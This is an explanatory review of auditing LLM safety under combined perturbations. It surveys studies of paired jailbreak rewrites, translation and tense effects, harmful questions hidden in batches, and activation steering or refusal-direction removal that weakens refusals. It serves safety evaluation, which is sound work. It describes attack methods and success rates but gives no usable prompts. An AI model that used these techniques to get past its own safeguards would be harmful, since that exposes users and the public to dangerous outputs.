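# Can safety behaviours that appear only under combined perturbations be audited?

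## What does it mean for a safety behaviour to appear only under combined perturbations?

Auditors of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, test among other things whether a model still behaves safely under a perturbation, which is a deliberate or accidental change to its input, settings, activations or weights. A safety behaviour is something a model does that prevents harm, such as refusing a dangerous request, adding a warning or correcting itself. An interaction occurs when the combined effect of two or more perturbations does not follow from their separate effects. Interactions are a problem because auditors very often test one change at a time.

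Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in plain English. Condition A translates the request into another language, and condition B wraps it in a fictional story. Suppose also that neither condition has any effect alone.

| Condition A | Condition B | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | refuses |
| present | absent | refuses |
| absent | present | refuses |
| present | present | answers |

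An auditor who changes one thing at a time tests the plain request, a translation of it, and the original request inside a fictional story, and sees the model refuse all three. A model without the weakness would also refuse all three, so these tests can't distinguish the two models, however often they are repeated. Only a test that combines translation with the fictional story can distinguish them. An auditor whose baseline already included the story would therefore find the failure just by translating the request.

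The same problem occurs in other engineered systems. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for electrical engineers and computer scientists, gives the example of a policy for ordering jobs on a computer that helps only when the load is high and a few jobs are very long. Varying the load while all jobs are short shows no benefit, and neither does varying job length while the load is low.

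The share of combinations that one-at-a-time testing misses grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and a tester who switches on one condition at a time visits 11 of them. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, make the same point about quantities that vary continuously. They treat the possible inputs as a cube with the baseline at its centre. Moving one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every test point lies within a sphere that just touches the faces. The sphere fills about half the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25% with ten. Modellers keep using the method partly because its results are easy to interpret, since if only one input moved, that input must have caused the change. The method is also adequate where effects are known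 to simply add up.

The direct remedy is a full factorial design, which tests every combination. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses one to measure how manipulative phrasing affects models. Its design combines one two-valued factor in the system prompt with four styles of phrasing, each present or absent, which makes 32 versions of each task. With twenty two-valued factors, each task would need more than a million versions.

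Existing test sets contain cases close to the pattern in the truth table. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates models that take in text and images together. One of its test sets, SIUO, pairs a safe text with a safe image, but their combined meaning can lead to unsafe output. A filter that checked the text and the image separately would miss this risk.

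### How a model learns to refuse, and how testers measure it

Developers first train a model on very large amounts of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't teach it to refuse reliably. In safety fine-tuning, they train it further on data chosen to make it safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings of the model's answers as a reward signal, making highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

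*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally trained its models to comply fully if the user's intent seemed acceptable and to refuse outright if it did not. The resulting behaviour could be brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording. For GPT-5, the company moved to a method that scores the answer instead of the request. The reward is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, so a clearly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. At least under refusal training, then, whether a model refused could depend on cues in the wording as well as on the information requested, and many perturbations change such cues.

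Red-teaming is the systematic search for ways to make a system misbehave. In AI, it often means looking for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). An input designed to get past a model's safeguards is a jailbreak. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. With thousands of answers to label, they often use a judge model, another language model instructed to mark each answer as safe or unsafe.

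The judge is itself a source of error. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choio and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge against 10,798 labelled outputs and found it right 94.35% of the time. If the judge erred equally often on safe and unsafe answers, a model that never failed would still appear to fail on almost 6% of requests. Errors of that size matter a great deal when the rates being compared are only a few per cent. The paper also added a second check, counting an attack as successful only if the answer also served the original harmful request.

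### What an auditor can change

Inputs are the easiest thing to perturb. A tester can translate a request, reword it, put it in a story or lead up to it over several conversation turns. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), a study of GPT-4-series models, warns that a model that looks robust on a single prompt may refuse unreliably when the tester rephrases it slightly.

Whoever deploys the model chooses its settings, which include the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's message), the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word) and the tools the model may use, such as web search or email. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares system prompts that encourage refusing with ones that encourage answering. All 13 models refused more readily under the first kind. Their ability to tell safe from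 unsafe requests changed less, and by different amounts in different models. So a refusal rate measured under one system prompt is a poor guide to the rate under another.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ran 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the spread of success probabilities across prompts changed considerably. An auditor who looked only at the average would have missed this change.

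A model's internals are its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Developers change the weights whenever they train a model further, sometimes with several changes at once, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Researchers can also add a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs (activation steering) or disable a component to see what it contributes (ablation). These interventions require access to the internals. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) makes the usual distinction between black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and observe outputs, and white-box attackers, who also have the weights and internal states. The same distinction applies to auditors. An auditor with only a chat window can combine a translation with a story, but cannot test whether the translation becomes dangerous after a small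 change to the weights.

### Failures and hidden protections

A behaviour that appears only under a combination may be a failure, as in the truth table, or a protection. Yuan and colleagues describe an OpenAI policy that gives an example of a protection. A user who asks about the methods of car thieves may receive a broad overview, but if a user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should politely refuse, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. An auditor who tested the question alone would see only an answer. The example matches the truth table loosely, since a stated intent to harm might lead to a refusal whatever the question.

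A stricter case would be a backup mechanism that stays idle while the main one works. Disabling either one alone would change nothing visible, because the other would still make the model refuse. The model would answer harmful requests only if both were disabled. The table is the same as before, but where missing a dangerous combination makes a model look safer than it is, missing a backup leads a researcher to conclude that a component does nothing for safety when it is one of two that maintain the behaviour.

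A behaviour's interaction strength, written *t*, is the number of conditions that must hold together for it to appear. In the truth table, *t* = 2. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a software fault that occurs only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. If a third condition were necessary, *t* would be 3, and a tester who tried every pair while holding everything else at the baseline would miss the fault.

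For language models, the count depends on how the auditor divides up the situation. A fictional story in a foreign language can count as one perturbation or two. The harmful request is also a condition, but testers normally take it as given and count only what they add to it. A value of *t* is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the conditions counted.

### When a combination counts as synergy

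A model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, so testers compare how often it refuses. Each perturbation also usually has some effect alone. To judge whether a combination of perturbations has more effect than expected, testers need a rule for predicting the combined effect from their separate effects. A synergy is an interaction in which the combined effect is larger than the rule predicts.

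A model might fail on 2% of harmful requests at baseline, 10% under condition A, 12% under condition B and 25% under both.

The least demanding rule is that the combination must beat its stronger part. Here it does, by 25% to 12%. Pharmacologists call this rule the highest-single-agent model, and Bugnot and colleagues apply it to pairs of jailbreak rewrites. They also check that traces of both rewrites survive in the final prompt, because the second rewrite can wipe out the first. The choice of comparison changed their results. Putting a fictional frame around an already rewritten request often raised success above that of the first rewrite alone, but the fictional frame worked better still by itself, so the pair did worse than its stronger part.

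A second rule treats A and B as independent causes of failure. The model holds firm on 98% of requests at baseline, 90% under A and 88% under B. A therefore reduces the rate to 0.90/0.98, or about 91.8%, of its baseline value, and B reduces it to 0.88/0.98, or about 89.8%. If the two act independently, the model holds firm under both on 0.98 × 0.918 × 0.898, or about 81%, of requests. The predicted failure rate is then about 19%, which is lower than the observed 25%.

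This is a version of the Bliss independence model from pharmacology. *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) gives a simpler form without a baseline, which predicts the sum of the two rates minus their product. Here that would be 20.8%, which is slightly too high because it counts the 2% baseline failure rate twice.

The most demanding of the three rules adds effects on the log-odds scale. The odds of failure, which are the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing, are 0.0204 at baseline, 0.111 under A and 0.136 under B. Condition A thus multiplies the odds by 5.44 and condition B by 6.68. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying these ratios, so the predicted odds under both conditions are 0.0204 × 5.44 × 6.68, or about 0.74. This corresponds to a failure rate of about 43%, well above the observed 25%.

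| Rule | Predicted failure rate | Observed | Synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the stronger part | 12% | 25% | yes |
| Beats independent causes | about 19% | 25% | yes |
| Beats addition on the log-odds scale | about 43% | 25% | no |

All of these answers are defensible. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, point out that if two factors do not interact on one scale, they must interact on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* likewise notes that when two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale. The rules agree only in special cases, such as the truth table, where A alone and B alone leave the failure rate exactly at baseline. All three rules then predict the baseline rate for the pair, so any real rise counts as synergy.

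Which rule to use depends on the question. Comparing the combination with its stronger part shows whether an attacker gains by combining two techniques. The independent-causes rule fits if the two conditions are thought to defeat separate safeguards. The log-odds rule fits a model in which both conditions push a single internal tendency to refuse in the same direction, and 25% would then suggest that their effects overlap.

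Pharmacologists argued over such rules for decades. In 1992, at a conference in Saariselkä, Finland, a group of them agreed that no single model was best and that anyone reporting synergy should name the one they used. Tang and colleagues observe that researchers have since tended to favour models with low expected responses, which make synergy easier to find. Auditors of language models could be tempted to do the same. They have to name their rule when they report synergy, and preferably they should choose it before they see the results.

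They also need enough tests. If the 25% came from 100 requests, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 17% to 34%, which includes the 19% expected if the causes were independent. Walter and Belo note that factorial trials in medicine are often too small to detect interactions. Synergy also doesn't measure danger. A pair that raises failures from 0.1% to 1% may be strongly synergistic under every rule, but a pair that causes failures on 60% of requests may be much more urgent even if it shows no synergy.

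### What an audit can claim

An audit, in the general sense, is a formal review of whether a system meets relevant standards. An audit of combined perturbations can support claims of detection, coverage or a bound, which differ greatly in strength.

Detection means finding a case. The auditors need a combination that produces the behaviour, a record of the exact model and settings, and enough repetitions to show that the result was not a fluke of sampling or of the judge. To show that the case is an interaction, they also need results for the baseline and for each condition alone. One good case proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one proves very little unless it is clear where the auditors looked.

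A coverage claim describes which combinations of conditions were tested. It requires a written list of the conditions, the values each can take and the interaction strength, *t*, that the tests were meant to cover. Five settings with two values each form ten pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, so complete coverage at *t* = 2 means that all 40 combinations occur somewhere in the tests. Each test includes one combination from every pair, so a small set of tests, called a covering array, can cover them all. NIST describes this kind of coverage as a static property of the test set. It can be complete even if the judge mislabelled a crucial answer, and it does not extend to conditions missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues note that developers of systems for open-ended use typically cannot anticipate every way in which people might use them, so the list for a chatbot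 will usually be incomplete.

A bound is a claim that the remaining risk is at most some figure, for example that the model fails on at most 1% of harmful requests under stated conditions of use. It needs a defined population. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is only an estimate of some underlying quantity, which has no clear meaning until the testers specify what counts as success, the distribution of harmful requests, and the attacker's resources and information. A bound on combined perturbations also needs a distribution over the combinations, and either a sample drawn from it or a defensible assumption linking the tested combinations to the untested ones. The choice of distribution can determine the result. Ordinary users may hardly ever combine a rare language, an odd system prompt and a fictional story, so a bound for them could be low and correct, but it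 would not hold for an attacker who knows that the combination works and uses it every time.

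## Do jailbreaks become stronger when they are combined?

Some jailbreaks become stronger when they are combined, but most combinations don't help. When Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair from twelve jailbreak techniques, most pairs did no better than the stronger technique alone. Several papers that report a powerful combination leave out one of the tests needed to show that its strength came from combining the techniques.

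### Why combinations might work

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a reason to expect combined jailbreaks to succeed. It proposes that safety training fails in two ways. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would go strongly against the first two goals. The other is mismatched generalisation. General training gives a model many skills that safety training never covered, such as reading unusual encodings, so the model may understand an encoded request and answer it without the usual caution.

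A prompt that exploits both weaknesses might succeed against a model that withstands each one separately. Wei and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-4. Encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, but doing both worked far better than doing either alone. They attribute the benefit of an encoded answer to the way its first words steer the rest, which some competing-objectives attacks also exploit.

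The same account implies that some combinations should work less well than a single jailbreak. An encoded request works only if the model can decode it, and adding a second disguise may leave the model unable to tell what the user wants. Wei and colleagues labelled such outcomes "unclear", since a confused answer is neither a refusal nor a successful attack. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two mechanisms as a hypothesis.

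Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, present a combined attack on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as evidence for mismatched generalisation. They report that success rose from 14.3% (one of seven harm categories) with one prompt element to 71.4% (five of seven) with three. However, their breakdown measures only one of the three elements alone. One pair of elements already reached five categories, so adding the third did not increase the total. If the other element in that pair, which was not tested alone, could reach five categories by itself, there would be no synergy.

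### Every pair of twelve techniques

Bugnot and colleagues avoided this gap by first measuring each technique alone. The techniques included translation, paraphrase, encryption, character-level obfuscation, fictional framing, role-play and false claims of special privileges. A language model applied each one to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and the researchers sent the rewritten prompts to DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

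Most of the techniques were weak. Their average success rate was 11.9% on DeepSeek, 14.8% on GPT-3.5 and 7.0% on GPT-4. Fictional framing raised these averages considerably, succeeding on 63.1%, 69.9% and 46.6% of requests. The other eleven techniques averaged about 7%, 10% and 3%. Obfuscation and prompt injection (telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions) almost never worked.

The researchers then applied the twelve techniques two at a time, which gives 132 ordered pairs because either technique can come first. A pair counted as a success only if traces of both rewrites survived and the pair worked better than the stronger of its two techniques alone. The researchers had language models check for traces of each technique, and the models agreed with human labels about 92% of the time on a sample of 266 prompts. The researchers also excluded pairs whose rewrites survived together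 in fewer prompts than the median pair's did, a cut-off of 134 of the 520 prompts for DeepSeek.

Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the 132 ordered pairs passed, or roughly 7 to 18 pairs. No pair improved on its parts across all three models, and some chains that passed on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 failed on GPT-4. A combination that breaks one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and an auditor can't establish that a new model is safe by replaying pairs that worked on an old one.

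Order matters because the second rewrite acts on the output of the first. Most chains that began with character-level obfuscation produced no prompts in which both rewrites survived, because the scrambled characters interfered with the next step. Applying the same obfuscation last can leave the earlier rewrite intact. An auditor who tests a pair of rewrites in only one order may therefore miss a failure that the other order would produce.

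Keeping both rewrites in the prompt wasn't enough for a jailbreak to succeed either. Chains that combined prompt injection with obfuscation, translation, encryption or paraphrase kept both rewrites in 338 prompts on average, but succeeded on only 0.76% of them.

A single strong technique can make a pair look synergistic, as the chains ending in fictional framing showed. On GPT-4, role-play succeeded on 1.7% of requests and fictional framing on 46.6%. Suppose a chain of the two succeeded on 40%. That would be more than twenty times the rate for role-play, but an attacker would do better using fictional framing alone.

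Their own figure of 5% to 14% is uncertain. They calculated each pair's success rate only on prompts where both rewrites survived, but each single technique's rate on all 520 prompts. If the surviving prompts were easier or harder to jailbreak than the rest, the comparison would be biased. They also counted any increase over the pair's stronger technique as a gain, however small, so chance could affect the result. With 134 prompts, a measured rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 16%, so some of the gains may be noise, and the researchers may have missed some real ones.

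### Language and tense

The best factorial evidence on more recent models comes from Said and Sani's *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025). They wrote 60 harmful requests about threats familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and homemade guns. They put each into English and Hausa, a major West African language, and into four time frames: present, past, future and a more complicated mixture of times. They tested all eight versions on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, for a total of 1,440 tests. The table gives the percentage of safe responses for three of the time frames.

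| Model | Language | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | English | 61.7 | 16.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | Hausa | 30.0 | 15.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | English | 26.7 | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hausa | 33.3 | 16.7 | 48.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | English | 40.0 | 15.0 | 56.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Hausa | 48.3 | 21.7 | 76.7 |

The effect of translation depended on the model and the tense. Switching GPT-5.1 from English to Hausa lowered its safety by almost 32 percentage points in the present tense but by less than 2 in the past tense. Claude and Gemini were safer in Hausa than in English in all three individual time frames, but less safe when the time frames were mixed.

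GPT-5.1 responded safely to 15.0% of past-tense requests in Hausa and 16.7% in English, a difference of one request out of 60. Past-tense wording accounted for nearly all of the drop in safety, and translation added little. If Hausa and the past tense had weakened the model independently, it would have responded safely to only about 8% of requests when they were combined. These results count against Said and Sani's description of the combination as a case of vulnerabilities compounding each other.

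The most striking protective combination is Hausa with the future tense, where Claude's safety rate was 76.7%. Each change raised safety separately, and adding their effects on the log-odds scale predicts about 65%. Said and Sani suggest that an unfamiliar language and a speculative question both make the model uncertain, and that the two kinds of uncertainty reinforce its caution, but they did not examine the model's internals to test this. The 12-point excess is only about seven requests, which could easily be chance if the four groups of 60 are treated as independent samples. The same requests appear in all four groups, so a paired analysis might give a clearer answer.

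Labelling errors add more uncertainty. Said and Sani used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label responses, and human experts agreed with it on 86.7% of a sample of 270. In a separate check, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Errors of this size would not account for the large effect of the past tense, but they might account for the smaller differences between combinations.

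### When different wordings fail on different requests

A model can also look much less safe when tested across several perturbations than under any one of them, even if the perturbations don't interact. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of each of 370 harmful requests: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. They sent each version separately to five models.

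No single wording of the requests was the most dangerous for every model. In 20 comparisons with the original wording, only six differences were statistically significant, and in most of those six the new wording made the model safer. But different requests failed under different wordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of requests under the original wording, its worst, and to 27.8% under at least one wording. Across the five models, the share of requests that failed under at least one wording was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the share that failed under the model's worst single wording.

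Repetition alone did not produce the extra failures. Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and found no additional unsafe requests. The five versions also failed on many of the same requests. Had they failed independently, the union would have been 26% to 58%, instead of the observed 12% to 28%.

A union is almost always larger than its largest member when different requests fail under different wordings. Suppose translation makes a model answer requests 1 to 10 out of 100, and a fictional story makes it answer requests 11 to 20. The union is 20%, twice the rate for either change alone, but the tester still doesn't know how the model would respond to a translated story. An interaction like the one in the truth table requires a request that the model answers only when both changes are present.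 Zhou and colleagues never combined two of their versions, so they could not observe such an interaction.

Auditors who test jailbreaks one at a time can find all the failures in a union if they record which requests failed and don't just compare averages, but they can't find the interaction.

The union is also a stricter comparison for the pairs in Bugnot and colleagues' study. If two techniques each succeed on 10% of requests, with no overlap, a chain that succeeds on 12% passes their test because it beats either technique alone. But an attacker who tried both techniques separately would succeed on 20%. Passing the test therefore shows that the chain improves on a single attempt, but not that it succeeds on requests where both techniques fail.

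### A harmful request among harmless ones

Batch prompting puts several questions into one prompt so that a model can answer them together. Companies use it to save money because the model processes shared instructions only once. *Safety in Batches* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a model may refuse a harmful question on its own but answer it when the other questions in the batch are harmless. In April 2026, on a set of 100 harmful questions, this attack succeeded on 52% with GPT-5.3, 66% with Claude 4.6 Sonnet and 53% with Gemini 3 Flash. None of the three models answered any of the questions when they were asked plainly.

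Kim and colleagues' prompts also contained instructions that discouraged refusals. To find out how much these instructions contributed, they tried them with a single question. The next table shows the range of results across GPT-5.3, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and two smaller open-weight models.

| | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question alone | 0–2% | 1–3% |
| Harmful question in a batch | not reported | 52–66% |

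The instructions alone do very little, which shows that the attack needs the batch. Kim and colleagues conclude that the batch structure is the main cause, but they did not test a batch without the instructions, so the attack may need those too. If a plain batch succeeded on 60% of questions, batching would be a single perturbation with a large effect. If it succeeded on 2%, the combination would be one of the clearest interactions yet measured in a commercial model.

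Kim and colleagues also lengthened the prompt to more than four times its original size with irrelevant text. The attack's success on one open model barely changed, so length alone is not the cause. They then trained simple classifiers to detect harmful content from the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. At the harmful question itself, the classifier gave a harmfulness score of 0.91 out of 1. At the end of the prompt, the score fell from 0.85 for a batch of two questions to 0.17 for a batch of ten. The model's internal states seem to contain a signal of harm where the question occurs, but that signal seems to fade by the time the model starts to answer.

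Adding more harmful questions to the batch made the attack weaker. On GPT-5.3, the success rate fell from 52% to 9% with two harmful questions and to zero with three. An auditor who put several harmful questions into each batch to save time would therefore see almost no failures on GPT-5.3, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model handles batches safely.

Batching also weakened a separate safeguard. Llama Guard 4, a model that screens prompts for harmful content, flagged 92% of the harmful questions when they came alone but only 27% in batches of nine. But the attack was easy to defend against once the researchers knew about it. They trained two open models on 500 batched examples to prefer answers that refused only the harmful question, and the attack's success rate fell below 1%.

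### What people do when they try to break a model

Human attackers often combine techniques. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model. The tasks ranged from obtaining dangerous information to extracting a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and succeeded in 185 (13.6%). The researchers labelled the techniques in each conversation, and most received more than one label.

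The most successful pair combined prefix injection, which dictates how the answer must begin, with a technique that mixes legitimate and harmful goals. It worked in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), more than double the overall rate. But combined attacks that included prefix injection succeeded 31.1% of the time as a group, so adding the second technique made no visible difference. With only 20 conversations, the pair's 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 52%.

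These data can't show whether combining techniques helps, because the students chose which ones to use. Combinations would look weaker than they are if students added a second technique only after the first had failed, and stronger if the best attackers combined techniques most often. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Getting the model to break an arbitrary restriction had a success rate of 48%, so any technique that students favoured for that task would look better than it was. Giarrusso and colleagues do provide a record of which combinations people actually try, which the automated studies lack. An auditor could use such a record to decide which combinations to test first.

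### Would a cleverer search find more on current models?

Bugnot and colleagues tested old models with simple chains, and an attacker who learns from each failed attempt should do better. They accept this and describe their result as a lower bound on the threat. They chose models that weak attacks could sometimes get past, fixed the order of each chain in advance, and stopped at two steps. Their figure of 5% to 14% comes from twelve particular techniques, so it isn't the share of all possible combinations that work. An attacker also doesn't need a large share. If only seven pairs out of 132 work on a model, someone who can try them all will find one quickly.

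Experienced attackers build complicated combinations for newer systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from skilled red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Some use a single mechanism, others stack several, and 19 involve ciphers. The collection shows that stacked attacks can work well enough for experts to use them, but not how often stacking helps, because people tend to keep and submit the attempts that worked.

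More elaborate attacks aren't always stronger. Kim and colleagues compared batching with seven published jailbreak methods. On GPT-5.3, six of the seven succeeded on at most 3% of questions, while batching succeeded on 52%. One encryption-based method reached 85% on Gemini 3 Flash but 12% on Claude 4.6 Sonnet. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), which compares variants of a single attack on frontier commercial models, also found that no variant was best for every model and every judge. These studies compare whole attacks, not the pairs of techniques within them, but they suggest that newer models still differ widely in which attacks work on them.

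Automated search makes the question harder to answer, because a search can succeed without finding any interaction. Making many attempts raises the chance of at least one success. If an attack works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87%. Zhou and colleagues point out that best-of-N jailbreaking, which samples hundreds of randomly altered prompts, benefits from the number of attempts and from randomness in the model's answers. A search may also find one very strong technique and combine it with useless ones, as happened in the chains with fictional framing. Bugnot and colleagues note that Rainbow Teaming and WildTeaming, which recombine attack tactics, make red-teaming more effective but don't isolate how pairs of tactics interact.

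The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that current models are safe from combined attacks, but it doesn't establish that interactions are common. To find out, evaluators could take a successful prompt from an adaptive search, remove its components one at a time, and give each reduced version as many attempts as the full one. If the attack still worked without a component, it didn't need that component. If every reduced version failed, the attack needed all of its components.

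## Can changes inside a model combine with inputs, or with each other, to weaken safety?

Changes inside a model can make prompt attacks much more effective, even when the altered model still refuses most harmful requests made without an attack. Researchers have shown this most clearly with activation steering. There is less evidence that internal changes combine with each other, because few studies of fine-tuning, compression or merging tested models with neither change, each change alone, and both. The experiments mostly use fairly small open-weight models, since outside researchers can't alter the internals of commercial ones.

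### Steering and the refusal direction

Steering adds a vector to the activation, the list of numbers that a layer computes for each word or word fragment:

h′ = h + m·v

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and m sets the strength. A negative m pushes the activation the opposite way.

To find a vector for a trait such as sycophancy, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, gave a model multiple-choice questions, once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the opposite answer. The average difference between the two sets of activations is v. Researchers calculate the refusal direction in a similar way, from harmful and harmless requests:

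r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing this direction from a model's activations makes it answer harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. To remove it, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·r̂) r̂

In this formula, r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and h·r̂ measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

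Refusal may depend so heavily on one direction because of the training data. In a case study of a model with one billion weights, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that refusals with the same opening words, such as "I'm sorry", push activations the same way during training. More varied openings made refusal harder to remove.

A steering vector designed for another purpose can affect refusal if it points partly along or against the refusal direction. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with the refusal direction along the first. The steering vector (−0.6, 0.8) acts mainly on the second dimension, but at strength 1 it also lowers the activations' refusal component by 0.6. Removing the vector's own refusal component would leave (0, 0.8).

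### Steering combined with prompt attacks

Li and colleagues steered six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 32 billion weights. They used vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests, plainly and with two simple attacks. One attack dictates the opening of the answer, and the other forbids apologies and disclaimers.

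Without an attack, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With an attack, the increase often exceeded 30 points and reached 57. Some vectors made the models safer, lowering the rate by up to 50 points. The attack's influence on steering's effect varied between models. Averaged over all traits and strengths, steering changed Qwen 14B's success rate by 3.3 points without an attack and by 20.6 points when the attack dictated the opening. For Llama 7B, the averages were 1.5 and 2.8 points, and for Qwen 3B, steering's effect was smaller with the attack than without it.

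The paper's most prominent example is Qwen 14B steered towards self-awareness. The model answered 4% of harmful requests without steering, 42% with steering, and 80% with both steering and an attack. Steering alone rarely changed a model's rate by anywhere near the 38 points seen here.

The example also leaves out the success rate of the attack alone, which is needed to tell how much the combination added. Li and colleagues plot that rate on a chart but don't print the number. The largest increase they attribute to steering anywhere in the study is 57 percentage points, so the attack alone must have succeeded on at least 23% of requests.

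That limit rules out synergy on the log-odds scale. If the attack alone succeeded on 23% of requests, the log-odds rule predicts about 84% for the combination, which is above the observed 80%, and a higher attack-only rate would raise the prediction. The independent-causes rule doesn't settle whether there was synergy, because it predicts about 53% if the attack-only rate was 23%, but 80% if it was about 67%.

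One request in the paper does follow the truth table exactly. Qwen 14B refused to explain how to counterfeit money when asked plainly, when steered towards sycophancy, and when the prompt dictated the opening of the answer. It complied when the researchers combined the steering with the dictated opening. The other attack gave the same pattern. The model always chose its most likely next word, so random sampling can't explain the difference. The interaction is clear, but Li and colleagues picked this request as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

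Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, ran the full two-by-two design on 400 harmful requests. They steered models for ordinary commercial purposes, either to comply more readily or to write answers in JSON, a standard data format. Their main attack uses a language model to rewrite each request repeatedly, combining several persuasion techniques. The table gives success rates in per cent, along with the combined rates expected under two of the synergy rules.

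| Model and steering | Neither | Steering alone | Attack alone | Both | Independent causes predict | Log-odds rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, JSON | 0 | 11.5 | 77 | 88.75 | 80 | undefined |
| Llama-3 8B, compliance | 4 | 36 | 73 | 93 | 82 | 97 |

Both combinations succeeded more often than the attack alone and more often than the independent-causes rule predicts, by more than sampling error is likely to explain. But the Llama-2 result is almost exactly the sum of the two separate rates, and the Llama-3 result is below the log-odds prediction. The log-odds rule can't be applied to Llama-2 because the baseline odds are zero. Whether steering is a "force multiplier" for attacks, as Xiong and colleagues call it, therefore depends on which rule is used.

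The attack also revises its prompts in response to the model's answers, so the prompts that succeeded against the steered model may differ from those that succeeded against the original. Some of the increase may therefore come from the attack adapting to the steering. A real attacker would adapt too, but a test of the interaction itself would send identical prompts to both models.

Xiong and colleagues removed most of the effect by including examples of harmful requests with refusals when they made the steering vector. The steered Llama-3 then answered 5% of plain harmful requests and 76% under attack, close to the unsteered model's 4% and 73%.

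*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with steering meant to reduce unnecessary refusals. Steered models generally still refused plain harmful requests, but all of them became easier to jailbreak. An auditor who tried jailbreaks only on the unsteered model, and tested the steered one only with plain harmful requests, would miss this.

### How much does the refusal direction explain?

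Li and colleagues expected a steering vector to weaken safety if it pointed away from the refusal direction. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For each of the nine vectors, they compared its similarity to the refusal direction with how quickly the attack success rate rose as they increased the steering strength.

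When the attack dictated the opening, similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but 2% in the sixth, Qwen 3B. Each regression has only nine points, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the relationship was also strong for the other attack and for the plain requests.

The regressions also show an interaction. In Qwen 14B, a given difference in similarity had about nine times as large an effect, in percentage points, under the dictated-opening attack as on plain requests. However, the success rate on plain requests was so low that it had little room to fall.

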